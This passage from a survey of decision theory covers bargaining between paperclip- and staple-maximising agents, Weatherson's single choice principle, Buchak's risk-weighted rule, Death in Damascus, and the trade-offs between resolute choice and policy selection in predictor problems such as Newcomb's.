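Independence is harder to preserve if the traders then adopt common preferences. Dai wondered whether reflective agents in all possible worlds should adopt a single compromise, and noted that it might not take the form of expected utility. He had earlier described two machines, one with the goal of having at least 60 per cent of the universe made into paperclips and the other with the same goal for staples. A merged machine that maximised an equally weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the machine with the less likely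 goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but no expected utility maximiser strictly prefers a coin toss to each of its results. A reader suggested tossing the coin first and then building an ordinary maximiser for the winner. This works if both machines trust the coin, and the machine they build satisfies independence even though the bargain that produced it doesn't.

A bargain across all possible worlds would also need weights for its members. Nesov proposed weighting agents by how likely they had been to come into existence. Critics asked how anyone could calculate that, and whether there would be so many possible agents that each would get almost nothing. Nesov admitted he had not worked out the details.

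### Planning for a single choice

Philosopher Brian Weatherson's *single choice principle* bears on both cautious agents and predictors. It covers problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. In such problems, it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point if and only if it is rational to do X once there. The idea is that "what should I do if p turns out to be true?" and "p is true, so what should I do?" are the same question.

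Weatherson argues that this forces Buchak's risk function to be r(p) = p. To see why, suppose an agent may face a choice between a sure utility of r(s) and a chance s of getting utility 1. These options are equally good under Buchak's rule, so the agent is indifferent when it reaches the choice. Now suppose the agent plans ahead, knowing that it will reach the choice only with probability p.

If it gets 0 otherwise, it remains indifferent beforehand only if

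r(ps) = r(p)r(s).

A risk function such as p² passes this test. But if it gets 1 otherwise, it remains indifferent only if

r(1 − p + ps) = r(s) + r(1 − p)(1 − r(s)),

and p² fails. With p and s both ½, the left side is 0.5625 and the right side is 0.4375, so the agent plans to gamble on something that it will later value no more than the sure option. Among the functions that pass the first test, only r(p) = p passes the second.

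Weatherson notes that violating his principle doesn't expose an agent to a sure loss. His objection is that the agent is inconsistent. A resolute agent can reply that planning and acting involve different questions. When it plans, it evaluates a whole gamble, including branches it may never reach, but only part of that gamble is left when it acts. It then has to explain why the answers to the two questions may differ.

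With Omega, the principle requires plan and action to agree but doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. An agent convinced that it should plan to pay can infer that it should pay, while one convinced that it should refuse on tails can infer that planning to pay was never rational. Weatherson takes the causal side and, with further assumptions, derives a form of *causal ratificationism*, on which an option is acceptable only if, when the agent supposes that it is about to take that option, no alternative would have better effects.

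### Choices that undermine themselves

Some predictor problems seem to have no option that passes this test. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting in the predicted city. An agent who settles on Damascus has reason to think that Death is there and that Aleppo would be safer, and the reverse holds for an agent who settles on Aleppo.

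The usual remedy is to randomise, if Death can't foresee the result. Suppose surviving is worth 100 and dying 0, going to Aleppo lowers the payoff by 10 whether or not the agent survives, and the chance of Death being in Damascus equals the chance that the agent goes there. When that chance is 0.55, an expected utility maximiser values both cities at 45. Any mixture of the two is also worth 45, so the agent has no reason to abandon its randomised plan.

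This last step relies on expected utility being linear in probability. The cautious agent with r(p) = p² is also indifferent between the cities at 0.55, and values each at 20.25. But it values the random choice between them at only about 19.02, because the mixture has a wider range of outcomes. It would rather go to either city than randomize, which brings back the original problem. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how the agent values gambles, even though the problem is about causes and predictions.

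Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, combines Buchak's rule with causal decision theory for problems of this kind and considers how risk aversion interacts with dynamic deliberation, in which the agent keeps adjusting its confidence that it will choose each option as it weighs them. That approach may suit a cautious agent better. In the example above, the agent can stop deliberating when it is 55 per cent confident of going to Damascus, because neither city then looks better, and it never has to prefer a randomised act.

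### Which combinations fail

A complete theory of choice must include rules for scoring a gamble, for matching each act to a gamble, and for relating later choices to earlier plans. Nearly any combination of such rules will produce a recommendation, but whether the combination is acceptable depends on the requirements we set for it.

| Demand | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
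| Hammond's premises in every ordinary tree | Any scoring rule that violates independence | Other rules, if the agent gives up one of the premises |
| No sure loss through a series of trades | The cautious agent's rule, reapplied after each piece of news | The same rule with resolute choice |
| Plan and action agree when there is one choice | Buchak's rule, unless r(p) = p | Buchak's rule, if planning and acting raise different questions |
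| No reason to avoid free information | Many non-separable rules without commitment, and some expected utility maximisers facing predictors | Choosing a policy in advance, if ignoring the news is one option and leads to the same gamble |
| The best average result by the prior when facing Omega | Conditioning on tails before choosing, whatever the scoring rule, unless the agent thinks it may be a simulation | Selecting a policy and letting the forecast vary with it |

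Resolute choice prevents sure losses because, if refusing every trade is among the available plans, a plan that does worse than refusing in every branch can't be the best one, provided the scoring rule never favours such plans. The agent must foresee the whole decision tree, so an unexpected offer may still lead to a sure loss.

Policy selection protects an agent from harmful information in a similar way, since information only adds to the plans the agent can choose from. Without policy selection, predictors can make information harmful even to an expected utility maximiser. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent expects $990,000 if one box is opaque but $11,000 if both are transparent, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to see inside. An agent that selects policies has no reason to pay. Within expected utility theory, Nielsen proved in 2024, under his assumptions, that free information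 is never harmful exactly when the agent updates in the standard way and evaluates acts by a particular causal method.

Agents that judge an act by its lowest expected utility under several probability distributions face similar choices. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep an agent's later choices consistent with its plans by restricting which sets of distributions it may have. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff allow more sets, but they let how the agent updates depend on the options it faced, so its choices can depend on more than what can still happen.

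None of these repairs meets every demand. Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek argued in 2025 that Buchak's rule can recommend against itself when an agent has to choose which decision rule to follow, and resolute choice doesn't obviously help here. A causal expected utility maximiser has a similar difficulty, because before Omega's forecast it would choose a rule that pays.
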